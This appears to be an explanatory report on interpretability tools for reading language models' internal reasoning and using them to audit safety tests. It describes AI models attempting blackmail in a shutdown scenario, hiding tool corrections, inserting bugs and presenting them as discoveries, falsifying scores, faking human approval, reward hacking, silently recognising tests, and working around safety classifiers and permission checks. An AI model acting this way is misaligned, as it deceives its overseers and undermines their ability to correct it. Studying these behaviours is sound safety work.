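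All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance, and often did so without mentioning them. GPT-5.5 chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer when given no hint. For gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b, the difference was only 3 points, or about two of the 60 questions. With complex hints, the difference fell close to zero for most models. Opus 4.8 still followed many of the complex hints, but it nearly always showed the calculation.

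This is encouraging for monitoring written reasoning, although the experiment can't show whether the model is unable to work out the hint silently or becomes less likely to follow it after writing it out. The protection also depends on the model. When Opus 4.8 had to answer at once, its accuracy on hints that involved multiplying large numbers fell by at most 12 percentage points, while most of the other models needed written steps. These hints are easier than they look, because the remainder after dividing by 4 depends only on the last two digits of each number. As models learn to do more without writing, more of their reasoning presumably won't need to appear in the text.

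Some evidence suggests that activations can reveal what the text doesn't show. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), seven open models either solved mathematics problems or received the correct answer and wrote a justification for it. Both kinds of text ended in the same correct answer, but probes on the activations could tell them apart in every model. Classifiers that used only surface features of the text did little better than chance in five models, and the probes beat them by at least 0.10 in the other two, on a scale where chance is 0.5. However, the researchers had told the models to write justifications, and the activations may differ when a model does so unprompted. Detecting a justification also doesn't show how the model really reached its answer.

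### Four premises behind an internal explanation

To get from a readout to the model's reasons, a researcher needs something like the following argument:

1. The readout correctly names what the model represents.
2. The model used the named concepts to produce its answer.
3. It used nothing else that was important to the answer.
4. The words convey the role that each concept played.

If all four premises are true, the readout shows the model's reasons. People who quote a striking word from a readout often take the last three for granted.

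The evidence that the J-lens names concepts correctly is fairly good, at least in the middle layers and for concepts with single-token names. An NLA's fluent description is riskier because it can include invented details. The evidence that a model uses the concepts comes mainly from swaps and varies by task, since a model can contain the label "Spanish" and continue a Spanish passage without using that label. A swap can also work through a route that the model doesn't normally use, though the J-lens results make this unlikely as a general explanation.

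The other two premises are harder to defend, and a simple arithmetic problem shows why.

### Working through (4 + 17) × 2 + 7

Most people would add 4 and 17 to get 21, double it to get 42, and add 7 to get 49. The J-lens shows the same three numbers in Opus 4.5. They rise in the rankings together after the first third of the model's layers, then reach the top in that order, so it looks as if the model is solving the problem step by step.

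Gurnee and colleagues examined the steps more closely in Sonnet 4.5 by building an attribution graph, a diagram of how parts of a computation influence one another. At each layer and token position, each J-lens vector in the J-space part of the activation is a node labelled with its word, and the rest of the activation is an unlabelled node. They drew the links by calculating how small changes at one layer would affect the nodes at the next, then tested the graph with swaps.

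| Part of the problem | In the graph | After a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No link to 21 | Essentially no effect |
| 17 | A "seventeen" node with a link to 21 | Essentially no effect |
| 21 | A named node with a link to 42 | Replacing it with 63 gives 133 |
| × 2 | "Mult" and "doubled" nodes, but none for 2 | Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" gives 70 |
| 42 | A named node with a link to 49 | Replacing it with 63 gives 70 |
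| + 7 | No named node for 7, but a strong link to 49 from the remainder at that token | The implied answer becomes more likely, but 49 stays first |

The second half of the problem supports the step-by-step account well, because replacing 21 with 63 gives a different answer than replacing 42 with 63. The graph also includes a step that a written solution probably wouldn't mention, in which the model seems to combine "multiply" and "2" into one operation, doubling, before applying it to 21.

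The first addition is much less clear. The model must use both 4 and 17, since different numbers in the prompt would require a different answer. But the graph shows no contribution from a named 4, and neither swap has much effect, so Gurnee and colleagues place this addition outside the J-space. The swaps may also have come too late, since they made them only in the upper half of the layers and the model might have copied or combined the numbers earlier. In either case, the J-lens shows the result of the addition but not the method. The model could have found 21 by finding the sum's approximate size and last digit separately, much as Haiku added 36 and 59. A researcher who assumed that the model added 4 and 17 in the usual way would make the same kind of mistake Haiku made when it described its own method.

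The links and the swaps also give different results. "Seventeen" has a link to 21, but swapping it has essentially no effect, while swapping "doubled" changes the answer even though its link to 42 is weak. The links are based on small changes and the swaps make large ones, so neither is simply a more accurate version of the other. But a researcher who had only the graph would probably overestimate the importance of "seventeen" and underestimate that of "doubled".

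### Influence without a name

In the full graph, most of the influence on the output passes through the unnamed remainders. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the graph is only a partial account and call what it captures a "verbalizable skeleton" of the computation. The published diagram is simpler still, because they selected the parts that best showed its structure and grouped similar words together.

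The method also leaves out how concepts affect attention, because the researchers calculated the links while holding fixed which earlier tokens each attention head drew on. The graph can therefore show what information a head carried from the "17" token, but not why the head attended to that token. If a concept affects the answer mainly by directing attention, its link may look weak or be missing.

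A successful swap doesn't show that unnamed influences are small either. Suppose a model prefers its original answer to the replacement by 5 units, with 3 coming from a named concept and 2 from everything else. A swap that turns the 3 into −3 brings the total to −1, so the answer changes even though the unnamed influences supplied 40% of the original preference.

Some of this influence would not count as a reason in the ordinary sense. To answer "49", the model has to write a number, write it immediately, and avoid repeating the question. The processing behind this raises the score of "49", but also the scores of many other numbers. A better measure would be how much of the model's preference for 49 over other numbers passes through the remainders, which the published total doesn't separate out. The remainder at the "7" token clearly matters by this measure, because the model needs the 7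 to get from 42 to 49.

The two-hop experiments fit the third premise better. Edits outside the J-space had much less effect in these experiments, especially when the researchers held the J-space part fixed, so a readable concept may carry most of what distinguishes one answer from another. But this needs testing for each kind of task, and the first addition shows that it can fail even within a single sum.

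An internal explanation that leaves out the unnamed nodes has the same fault as a chain of thought that leaves out a hint the model used. The internal explanation is easier to correct in one respect, because researchers can measure how much influence passes through those nodes, while they have no similar measure of what a chain of thought omits.

### What the words mean

Even a complete list of the concepts a model used might not explain its answer, because the list doesn't show how the concepts are related. If the J-lens shows "manager", "blame" and "engineer" while a model summarises a dispute, the model may represent the manager as blaming the engineer, the engineer as blaming the manager, or nobody as to blame. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may organise its concepts in ways that a list of separate words can't show.

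In the arithmetic problem, the numbers appear in order across the layers, and swapping them shows what each one does. Words that seem to express an attitude, such as "BUT", are much harder to analyze this way. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes on which reasonable people differ, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food costs low. They then wrote the beginning of its reply, committing it to the option it had not preferred. Right after the words "Option A" or "Option B", "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens readout. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the option the researchers had chosen. In another 11% it ended its reply, and in the one remaining case it backtracked only to say that it had no preferences.

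The model's argument can't be a faithful explanation of the choice, because the researchers made the choice. Gurnee and colleagues see "BUT" as an internal objection that the model doesn't voice. The controls give this interpretation some support. "BUT" was much weaker when the researchers committed the model to its preferred option, so it isn't just a sign that a balanced argument is coming. It was also much weaker in the base model.

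But the other controls make the interpretation less certain. When the researchers had the model state a wrong fact, or attribute an absurd preference to someone else, it corrected itself or ended the reply in nearly every case. It argued for the mistake only 3% of the time. "BUT" was weaker in these cases too, even though the model actually objected in them. Words such as "false" and "despite" did appear there, so the model may represent different kinds of conflict with different words. Or "BUT" may only mark a departure from what the model would normally write, rather than an objection. Researchers could test this by removing the "BUT" direction and seeing whether the model argues for the option more readily. Without such a test, there is little evidence that the word affects what the model writes.

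The researchers also looked at replies in which Sonnet 4.5 played one of 40 characters, including a demon and a poet. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly just before the reply began, but not when the model was replying as Claude. The researchers suggest that the model is marking the reply as different from what it would normally say. That is reasonable, but "fictional" could equally describe the character, the story or the whole conversation. Which one it describes would matter if a researcher found the same word in a serious setting.

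"Damn" is even harder to interpret. It often appeared in the finished assistant's readout after an instruction not to think about something, and an English speaker will naturally read it as frustration at having failed. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it may be a trace of the model monitoring its own thoughts, but they call this more speculative than their interpretations of "BUT" and of the role-playing results. The base model failed about as often but produced "damn" much less, so the word can't be an automatic result of failure. But the assistant may only have learned to associate "damn" with this kind of instruction, and there were too few successes to compare with the failures.

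The J-lens direction for "damn" tends to make the model say the word, but that doesn't show that the direction functions in the model as frustration does in a person. For "doubled", the swap to "tripled" provides evidence about the direction's function as well as the word it makes the model say. Nobody has yet provided similar evidence for "damn".

### More than one explanation that fits

A more theoretical objection is that several explanations may fit the same model equally well, even after researchers have looked inside it. Swaps can help narrow them down, as in the arithmetic problem. A model could get 49 by doubling 4 and 17 separately and then adding 8, 34 and 7. This method gives the right answer for any numbers, so correct answers can't rule it out. But it never produces 21, so the fact that replacing 21 with 63 leads to 133 is good evidence against it.

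The same test doesn't rule out other alternatives. The model might double 21 or add 21 to itself. Replacing 21 with 63 gives 126 at the next step in both cases, and the two also give the same result for any other replacement. The "doubled" node favours the first description only if the word captures what the model is doing, which is the premise in question.

Méloux and colleagues showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that this problem is widespread in small networks. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Different parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and a single part could have several valid interpretations. When they started from a proposed algorithm and looked for it in the activations, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match it in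 several places.

Sutter and colleagues made a more general argument the same year, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Researchers often say that a network implements an algorithm if they can match its activations to the algorithm's variables so that changing an activation has the same effect as changing the matching variable. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the matching rule can be complicated enough. They even perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for choosing between names like Mary and John. The models couldn't do this task, so the match evidently came from the matching rule.

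One reply is to restrict the rule. The J-lens uses one fixed direction per word at each layer, which researchers calculate from unrelated text before they see the problem. The translation can't be changed to suit each proposed algorithm, so the proof doesn't make the J-lens's successes trivial. This reply is strong, but it assumes that models represent concepts as directions, and a model could represent some of its reasoning in another form. Even with fixed directions, there are many ways to divide an activation among the J-lens vectors, because they overlap.

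Méloux and colleagues consider a more practical reply, that an explanation may not have to be unique. It may be enough that it predicts what the model will do and lets people change its behavior. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the explanation is "double 21" or "add 21 to itself", because both give the same result for any number that replaces 21.

This seems right for many practical purposes, but two explanations can agree on every test so far and still disagree about a new situation, which is often what an auditor is worried about. For example, a model may behave well because it cares about honesty or because it follows a pattern common in its training data, and it matters a great deal which explanation continues to hold elsewhere. Researchers can distinguish the two only by finding a case in which they make different predictions, as the problem of 8, 34 and 7 does with 21.

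### Contributions instead of complete reasons

The claim that a readout gives the model's reasons needs all four premises, and even the arithmetic problem doesn't meet them. It takes much less to support the weaker claim that the model answered 49 instead of 70 because it represented "doubled" instead of "tripled". The researchers kept the prompt the same and changed only those two concepts, so this claim doesn't require the unnamed influences to be small. It also doesn't require a complete account of the role "doubled" plays in the model, because the change from 49 to 70 shows the relevant part of that role.

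A successful swap is evidence that the concept contributed to the answer. The evidence is stronger when the new answer is the one the replacement implies, but it applies only to the prompt the researchers tested. To claim that models usually work this way, researchers need results from many prompts, such as the 70% success rate on two-hop questions. A readout without an intervention supports only the claim that the concept was probably present, which is all we can currently say about "BUT" and "damn".

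Limited claims like these are still useful for checking written reasoning. If Sonnet 4.5 writes that it doubled 21 and then added 7, the swaps support the doubling and partly support the addition. If it writes that it got 21 by adding the units and then the tens, the J-lens can't confirm that. A researcher would need a tool that reads the part of the model where the addition happens.

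## What the tools have found in safety tests

Anthropic tests its models in invented situations that tempt them to misbehave. In the best-known one, an AI assistant with access to a company's email discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. A model that doesn't attempt blackmail may refrain because it objects to blackmail, or only because it has recognised the test. Researchers can't always tell which from its written answer, so they have looked for the reason in its activations.

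### The blackmail test

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to Sonnet 4.5 while it read the emails, before it wrote anything.

| Point in the transcript | Words near the top of the readout |
|---|---|
| Emails about the affair | leverage, black, compromise, scandal |
| End of the incriminating email | evidence, confirmed, leaked |
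| Announcement of the shutdown | threat, survival, shutdown, self, preservation |
| Timestamp showing that the shutdown is close | destruction, death, shutdown |
| Last position before the reply | leverage, threatening, assassination, murder, solution |

"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt. The table doesn't show that the model was forming a plan, because the words could reflect either what it was considering or what it recognised in the story. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of the 180 unedited runs that the researchers later sampled, so "leverage" and "threatening" are poor predictors of what it does.

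The researchers then tested whether recognising the test affected the model's behaviour. They took the tokens that reached the top 20 somewhere in six versions of the prompt and chose 28 that suggest an artificial situation, including "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "testing". They ablated the J-lens directions for these tokens at every position in the workspace layers and ran each version 30 times.

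| Result | Unedited model | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the edit had made no difference, the probability of all 13 attempts occurring in edited runs would be less than 1 in 8,000. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because runs of the same prompt resemble one another, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

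In the other 167 edited runs, Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail and usually gave an ethical reason, such as "blackmail is wrong regardless of my situation". Recognising the test is therefore not the only thing that keeps the model from blackmail.

It is less certain that removing test recognition in particular caused the 13 attempts. General damage might also make a model behave worse, and Gurnee and colleagues report no control for that in this experiment, such as removing 28 unrelated directions while disturbing the activations by the same amount. The published excerpts of the edited model's reasoning are coherent, which is evidence against severe damage but not against subtler damage. Some of the 28 tokens, such as "fake" and "sham", also relate to dishonesty in general, so removing them could affect how the model thinks about wrongdoing as well as about tests.

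The edit also changes what the model writes, which can affect the rest of a long reply. In unedited runs, the model often began by calling the situation "clearly a test of my ethics", and later text could build on that sentence. It rarely wrote such a sentence in edited runs. The word "test" is not among the 28 tokens, so the researchers did not simply block the usual phrase, although its direction probably overlaps with the one for "testing".

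The result is reasonable evidence that recognizing the test stops the model from blackmailing in a small share of runs. But 7% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail a real executive, because realistic emails would change many things in the model's activations and wouldn't completely remove the concepts "fake" and "experiment".

### Cases that researchers read by hand

In another case, involving prompt injection, an automated auditor told Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about, and the model chose recent interpretability research. The auditor returned fake search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Opus 4.5 did not mention these results in its reply and instead reported made-up progress in interpretability.

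At a position inside the false results, the J-lens gave "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". When the user asked whether the model had seen the results, the readout at the question mark changed to "transparency", "honest", "truth" and "disclosure".

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model recognised an attack and left the results out for that reason. The evidence that it recognised an attack is fairly strong, because so many words in the list point to the same idea. But the researchers didn't test whether this was why it left the results out. They could have done so by removing "fake" and "injection" and checking whether the model then mentioned the results. Recognising an attack also doesn't explain why the model made up good news instead of reporting its suspicion.

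Four more cases come from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release.

| What the model did | What the J-lens gave |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug in some code, inserted one and presented it as a discovery | "Panic" at the comma where it changed course, then "fake" on the verb "add" |
| Edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system | "Manipulation" as it typed the false values, and "realistic" in the sentence where it decided to make the edit |
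| Replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value without saying so | "Hiding" before the tool had responded, then "secret" just after the wrong output |
| Had a subagent (a second AI agent working for it) approve an action, then presented this as human approval | "Fake" and "fraud" while it wrote the message, then "unsafe" as it acted |

The invented bug is probably the most informative case, because "fake" appeared before the model had written any word about deception. A monitor that read only the text would have had less evidence at that point. But programmers routinely use fake data and mock objects, so an auditor would need to know how often "fake" appears in honest coding sessions. The four transcripts can't provide that figure, because the researchers already knew that each one involved misconduct.

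A single word can be misleading evidence of a model's intent. In the case of the replaced tool output, "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned anything wrong. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) had described tool calls as private, which accounts for the word without any plan to deceive.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied what seems to be the same situation, in which the right answer was 491 and a rigged tool returned 492. Their NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so they think the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead anyone. They then built an attribution graph, which suggested a simpler mechanism in which the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and relied more on that result than on the tool's output.

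None of these five cases includes a J-lens intervention, so they don't establish why the model acted as it did. They are good evidence that the lens can bring up relevant words in realistic transcripts, and they are a useful source of hypotheses.

### Two models with known flaws

Model organisms allow a fairer test because researchers know what the flaw is and can compare the model with a version that lacks it. Gurnee and colleagues used two. The first, from MacDiarmid and colleagues, had learned to reward hack, that is, to earn a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Gurnee and colleagues could compare four checkpoints from its training.

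| Checkpoint | Training | Deception words at the start of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary supervised training | Essentially none |
| After the documents | Synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks | Substantial |
| After coding practice | Reinforcement learning on coding tasks, in which the model learned to cheat and became misaligned more broadly | Most frequent |
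| After safety training | Further training that made its behaviour in chats look good but left problems in coding tasks | Fewer, but still present |

The researchers gave each checkpoint 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's system, and half included a test that the code had to pass. They counted how often "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and their variants reached the top ten in the workspace layers. They counted at the colon before the reply, at the word "I" when they forced the reply to begin with it, and over the first 20 tokens of the model's own reply. The contrast was strongest at "I".

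One prompt was a request for a function to check credit card numbers, and it included no test to cheat on. At the word "I", the baseline's list contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the lists for the other three checkpoints contained words like "fake", "secretly" and "deliberately". On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed no such words at any checkpoint. This fits the model's known flaw, which is specific to coding.

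Deception words were already common at the second checkpoint, when the model had read about cheating but had not yet practised it. The words may therefore reflect what the model has learned to associate with coding, rather than an intention to cheat on the current task. A comparison model that had read just as many documents condemning the same cheats would help to separate these explanations. In either case, the words could help an auditor decide which model to investigate, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular piece of code contains a cheat.

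The second model organism, like the Haiku 3.5 model that puts chocolate in recipes, comes from Marks and colleagues. Both have the hidden objective of catering to supposed biases in the reward models that score their answers. Gurnee and colleagues compared the second model organism with a version that lacked this objective. They used neutral questions ("What is 17 times 23?"), requests that touch on one of the biases (a recipe for banana bread) and questions about the model itself.

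At the start of the reply, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for all three kinds of prompt, most often for those that touched on a bias. Neither word appeared for the comparison model on any prompt. The logit lens showed neither word in the flawed model at the same positions, so the J-lens's correction for changes between layers mattered here.

The researchers already knew to look for "reward" and "bias", though. Most of the list was words like "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", which you would expect at the start of any reply. An auditor without the answer would have had to pick out the two relevant words and work out how they were connected.

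### An audit without the answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran that harder kind of test with NLAs. They based the auditor agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the earlier published exercise with the flawed Haiku 3.5 model. The auditor could talk to the flawed model and, depending on the version of the test, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models, not just notice that the habits were odd.

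According to Anthropic, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is an improvement on a difficult task, but auditors with an NLA still usually failed. The NLA mainly helped them connect a habit they had already noticed to its cause, and didn't help them find significantly more of the individual habits.

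The success may not come entirely from reading activations. The researchers trained the NLA on generic text, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the flawed model, which had been trained on documents about a made-up Oxford study of reward-model biases. When a description mentions that study, the information may come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. An auditor can use the description to find the flaw in either case. But if the information comes from the weights, the description doesn't show that the model's activations represented the biases when it suggested chocolate.

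Searching the training data was sometimes easier than reading the model. Auditors that could search only the early training text often found the made-up study in it almost immediately by looking for "reward model". The NLA gave no benefit in that version of the test.

### Measuring silent recognition of a test

If models often recognise tests without saying so in their responses, good results in those tests may overstate how well the models behave in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this silent recognition in Opus 4.6 by choosing 50 random tokens from each response and having the NLA describe the activation at each one. A grading model flagged the response if any of these descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 thought it was being evaluated. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

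In a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, the method flagged suspicion of being tested in 16% of responses, although the model never wrote that it had this suspicion. The method also flagged it in 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. Anthropic concludes that Claude suspects a test more often than it says. In one blackmail run where the model's reasoning never mentioned a test, a description included the phrase "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

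These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one description out of 50 is enough to flag a response. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning an evaluation, the method would flag 26% of responses. So a high rate can come from very occasional mentions, and doesn't mean the model is representing the test throughout. The researchers applied the same rule to real conversations, and the low rate there is better evidence that the method isn't just picking up errors.

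Some descriptions for SWE-bench problems named the benchmark, but recognising a benchmark is also different from suspecting a safety test. A model may identify a familiar format without changing its behaviour.

Gurnee and colleagues built a simpler measure from the J-lens:

score = average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words

They calculate this at each workspace layer and average the results. The unrelated words are mostly concrete nouns, such as "recipe" and "guitar". Suppose the log-probabilities are −6 for "fictional" and −8 for "simulation", and the unrelated words average −10. The score is then −7 − (−10), or 3. With natural logarithms, this means the readout favours the two test-related words over the others by a factor of about 20.

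This score ranked positions flagged by the NLA method above unflagged ones about 85% of the time (AUC 0.853), based on all 198 flagged positions out of about 94,000 and a sample of 594 unflagged ones. Gurnee and colleagues also repeated three checks that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used on the NLA method.

| Change | J-lens score | NLA method |
|---|---|---|
| Steering the model towards or away from "this is a test" | Moved in the expected direction in all six sets of tests | The same |
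| Rewriting prompts to look more like real use | Fell in all 11 sets, beyond the margin of error in eight | Fell or stayed the same in all 11 |
| Comparing 16 sets of tests with real use | 12 scored above internal coding sessions and 10 above claude.ai conversations | 10 had rates above 5%, compared with 4% for coding sessions |

The rewriting kept the task the same. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it.

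The J-lens score distinguishes tests from real use less well than the NLA method does. Real use typically scored about 1, and the highest-scoring tests, including the blackmail test, scored two to three points more. But six of the 16 sets of tests scored no higher than ordinary claude.ai conversations. The score may be useful for comparing two versions of a prompt, but a fixed threshold would misclassify a lot of material.

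### Why agreement between two tools is not enough

The two measures could agree and both be wrong, because they read the same model's activations and can respond to the same irrelevant features of the text. The NLA method flagged two of 50 coding sessions from real use, but in both, people were discussing how to design evaluations and the model was not being evaluated. "Simulation" would probably rank highly in such conversations too. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with "fictional", which may appear when someone is discussing a novel.

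The checks only partly establish whether the scores reflect a belief by the model that it is being tested. The researchers computed the steering direction as the difference between activations on a prompt stating that the model is being tested and activations on a matched prompt. Adding this direction puts test-related content into the model's activations, so a higher score shows that the tools can detect such content. It doesn't show that naturally occurring test-related content amounts to a belief about the model's own situation. Rewriting a prompt changes both its surface features and how likely it is to be a test, and either change could lower the scores.

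The model's own writing is a more independent guide, though an imperfect one. In the blackmail test, the NLA method flagged recognition of the test less often than Opus 4.6 wrote that it was being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, so they could easily miss the relevant sentence. But even the descriptions of tokens next to such a sentence often didn't mention a test, so the method itself missed some recognition that the model had put into words.

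Researchers can also remove the test-related directions and check whether the model behaves differently, as it did in the blackmail experiment. This evidence doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a word list. Pairing the intervention with a matched control would do more to validate these scores than adding a third readout tool.

### A fault traced to training data

The Russian reply to the message about vodka was one of several such cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts in which early versions of Opus 4.6 answered in a language that didn't fit the conversation (Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish). They searched the NLA's descriptions for names of languages and found that the language of the eventual reply appeared well before the model began to write in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

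The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user's "real" language as something other than English, often without any reasonable cue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

This is probably the strongest practical result for NLAs, because the final check didn't depend on whether the tool's descriptions were accurate. Finding the faulty training examples doesn't prove that they caused every language switch. Proving that would require training a model without them. But finding them gave the developers something specific to correct.

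Editing an NLA description can also change the model's behavior. The researchers tried this on the case in which Opus 4.6 gives an even number to get a reward, although the user asked for an odd one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of one token in the system prompt. They then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random edit.

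The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it seems to have changed how the model treated the reward, not just which answer it preferred. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and the sampling settings, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### What Anthropic uses before a release

The J-lens results are research demonstrations, published after Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. System cards, the reports developers publish about testing a new model, are better evidence of what developers use routinely. Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Opus 4.6 and again for Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card it published in April 2026.

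In one training transcript, the task forbade Mythos Preview from using macros (shortcuts that stand for a series of commands). It used one anyway and included the line "No_macro_used=True". The NLA's descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's text never mentioned one. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, also describes an automated pipeline that flagged training transcripts with extreme readings. It adds that steering Mythos Preview towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, while steering it towards negative ones reduced them. An emotion label may therefore be a poor guide to what a direction does.

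Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes a more developed process. The two products are the same model with different safeguards. Researchers first used linear probes for concepts such as "instruction violation" or particular emotions to find suspicious transcripts, then examined those transcripts with NLAs. This order makes sense because probes take much less compute to run.

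In one flagged transcript, Mythos 5 responded to a request for an exhaustive search by making a single tool call, announcing that there were no relevant papers, and stopping. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a token budget that was about to run out, although the model had 2.43 million tokens left. In another transcript, flagged by a probe for "feeling bored", a coding agent copied from a reference solution it had found in the project's history. A probe can therefore lead an auditor to a real problem even when its label seems barely related to that problem.

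Some NLA descriptions are more alarming than the text the model wrote. During a role-play about retraining, Mythos 5 calmly declined to consent and wrote that it would not sabotage anything, while NLA descriptions of the same tokens mentioned "weighing sabotage". Anthropic advises caution because NLAs invent details and the conversation was about autonomy and objections to retraining. A verbalizer might produce such phrases even if the model had not adopted the idea. In another case, Mythos 5 refused a harmful request and apparently suspected a test. Anthropic says it cannot determine whether the suspicion contributed to the refusal.

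### Does the model work for the user or for the grader?

The most thorough internal study in the June card is about grader awareness, a model's recognition during training that something will score its work. Anthropic studied a version of Mythos 5 different from the final one. As in the work on test recognition, researchers had an NLA describe 50 random tokens per transcript. A second grading step separated passive awareness of a grader from attempts to exploit it.

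Both kinds were more common in coding tasks that Anthropic had already classified as easy to exploit, and attempts at exploitation occurred almost entirely in those tasks. Both kinds also became more common during training. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer transcripts.

The researchers checked the NLA results with probes built from pairs of sentences, such as "The Assistant is writing code" and a version adding that a grader would score it. The probes gave higher readings on the transcripts that NLA had flagged. SAEs did not work for this, perhaps because no feature corresponded to such a complex idea.

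Anthropic then steered the model away from grader awareness, using edits weak enough that the quality of its output hardly suffered. As a control, it also steered with a direction made from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station. Steering against grader awareness made the model less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, praise its own conduct, or declare that it had followed instructions. The model's training reward also fell, most of all with the direction most specific to exploiting a grader.

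This is better evidence than a striking description alone because it combines two readout methods with an intervention and a control, but the conclusion is fairly modest. Grader awareness contributed to some superficial habits, and the researchers saw no severe increase in misaligned behaviour when they suppressed it. They did not test whether increasing grader awareness made the model cheat more.

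Grader awareness was low in transcripts of internal use, which suggests that the model distinguishes training from deployment. But when the researchers made training prompts look more like real use, the three habits became less common even though grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the prompts must also affect the habits.

### Release decisions and live monitoring

Anthropic now regularly uses these readouts in its assessments. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the analysis of model internals in the section on how far to trust the alignment assessment. This makes sense, because the main worry about behavioural tests is that the model may recognise that it is being tested.

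Decisions that a readout changed are harder to find. The search for faulty training data in Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of a readout guiding practical work. For Mythos 5, Anthropic made no changes to training in direct response to concerns about grader awareness, and did not consider the findings a cause for concern about the model's alignment. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from very low to low. It cited a series of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so it was responding to behaviour rather than to an internal readout.

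Live monitoring, which checks a model while people are using it, is a different task from auditing saved transcripts. Anthropic considers NLAs too computationally demanding even for large-scale monitoring during training. Probes and the J-lens need little enough compute for live monitoring in principle. Gurnee and colleagues propose using the J-lens to flag transcripts for human review, but they don't consider it sufficient for monitoring by itself.

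Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of new models. This monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. The September card reports these cases with other evidence from pilot use, separately from its analysis of model internals, so they don't show that activation readouts work as live monitors. Fable 5 has live classifiers that detect topics such as cybersecurity and can pass a request to an older model, but detecting a risky topic is much easier than working out why a model is doing something.

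All these examples come from Anthropic, which developed the J-lens and the NLAs it uses. They don't show whether OpenAI or Google relies on internal readouts when deciding to release a model.

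## What it means when a tool finds nothing

Most published audits with these tools concern transcripts in which something suspicious turned up, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also has to interpret readouts with nothing alarming in them. If the J-lens shows no sign of an intention to deceive, how strongly that supports the conclusion that the model has no such intention depends on how often the tool would have shown a sign if the intention had been there.

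### Coverage and detection rate

A tool's coverage is the share of a behaviour's causes that it can reveal. The detection rate is the share of flawed models that an audit using the tool flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound models that the audit flags.

Coverage and detection rate can differ a lot. Suppose a model's cheating has four causes and a tool can reveal only one of them, so its coverage is 25%. If every model that cheats has that one cause, and auditors always spot it, the detection rate is 100%. A tool that could reveal all four would still have a low detection rate if auditors usually read the wrong tokens.

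Researchers can estimate a tool's coverage by removing everything it reveals about a behaviour and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The reflection training experiment on Haiku 4.5 came close to this. Removing the J-lens directions for a list of ethics-related words undid most of the improvement on the fabricated-bug benchmark, but less of the improvement on the deceptive role-plays. Gurnee and colleagues think the remaining improvement on the role-plays depends on J-space contents outside their list, or on changes that the lens doesn't capture at the layers where they removed the directions.

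### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw, and a tool flags 60% of the flawed models and 5% of the sound ones. It then flags 60 flawed models and 45 sound ones, and finds nothing in 40 flawed models and 855 sound ones. A flag raises the chance that a model is flawed from 10% to 60/105, about 57%. Finding nothing lowers it from 10% to 40/895, about 4.5%.

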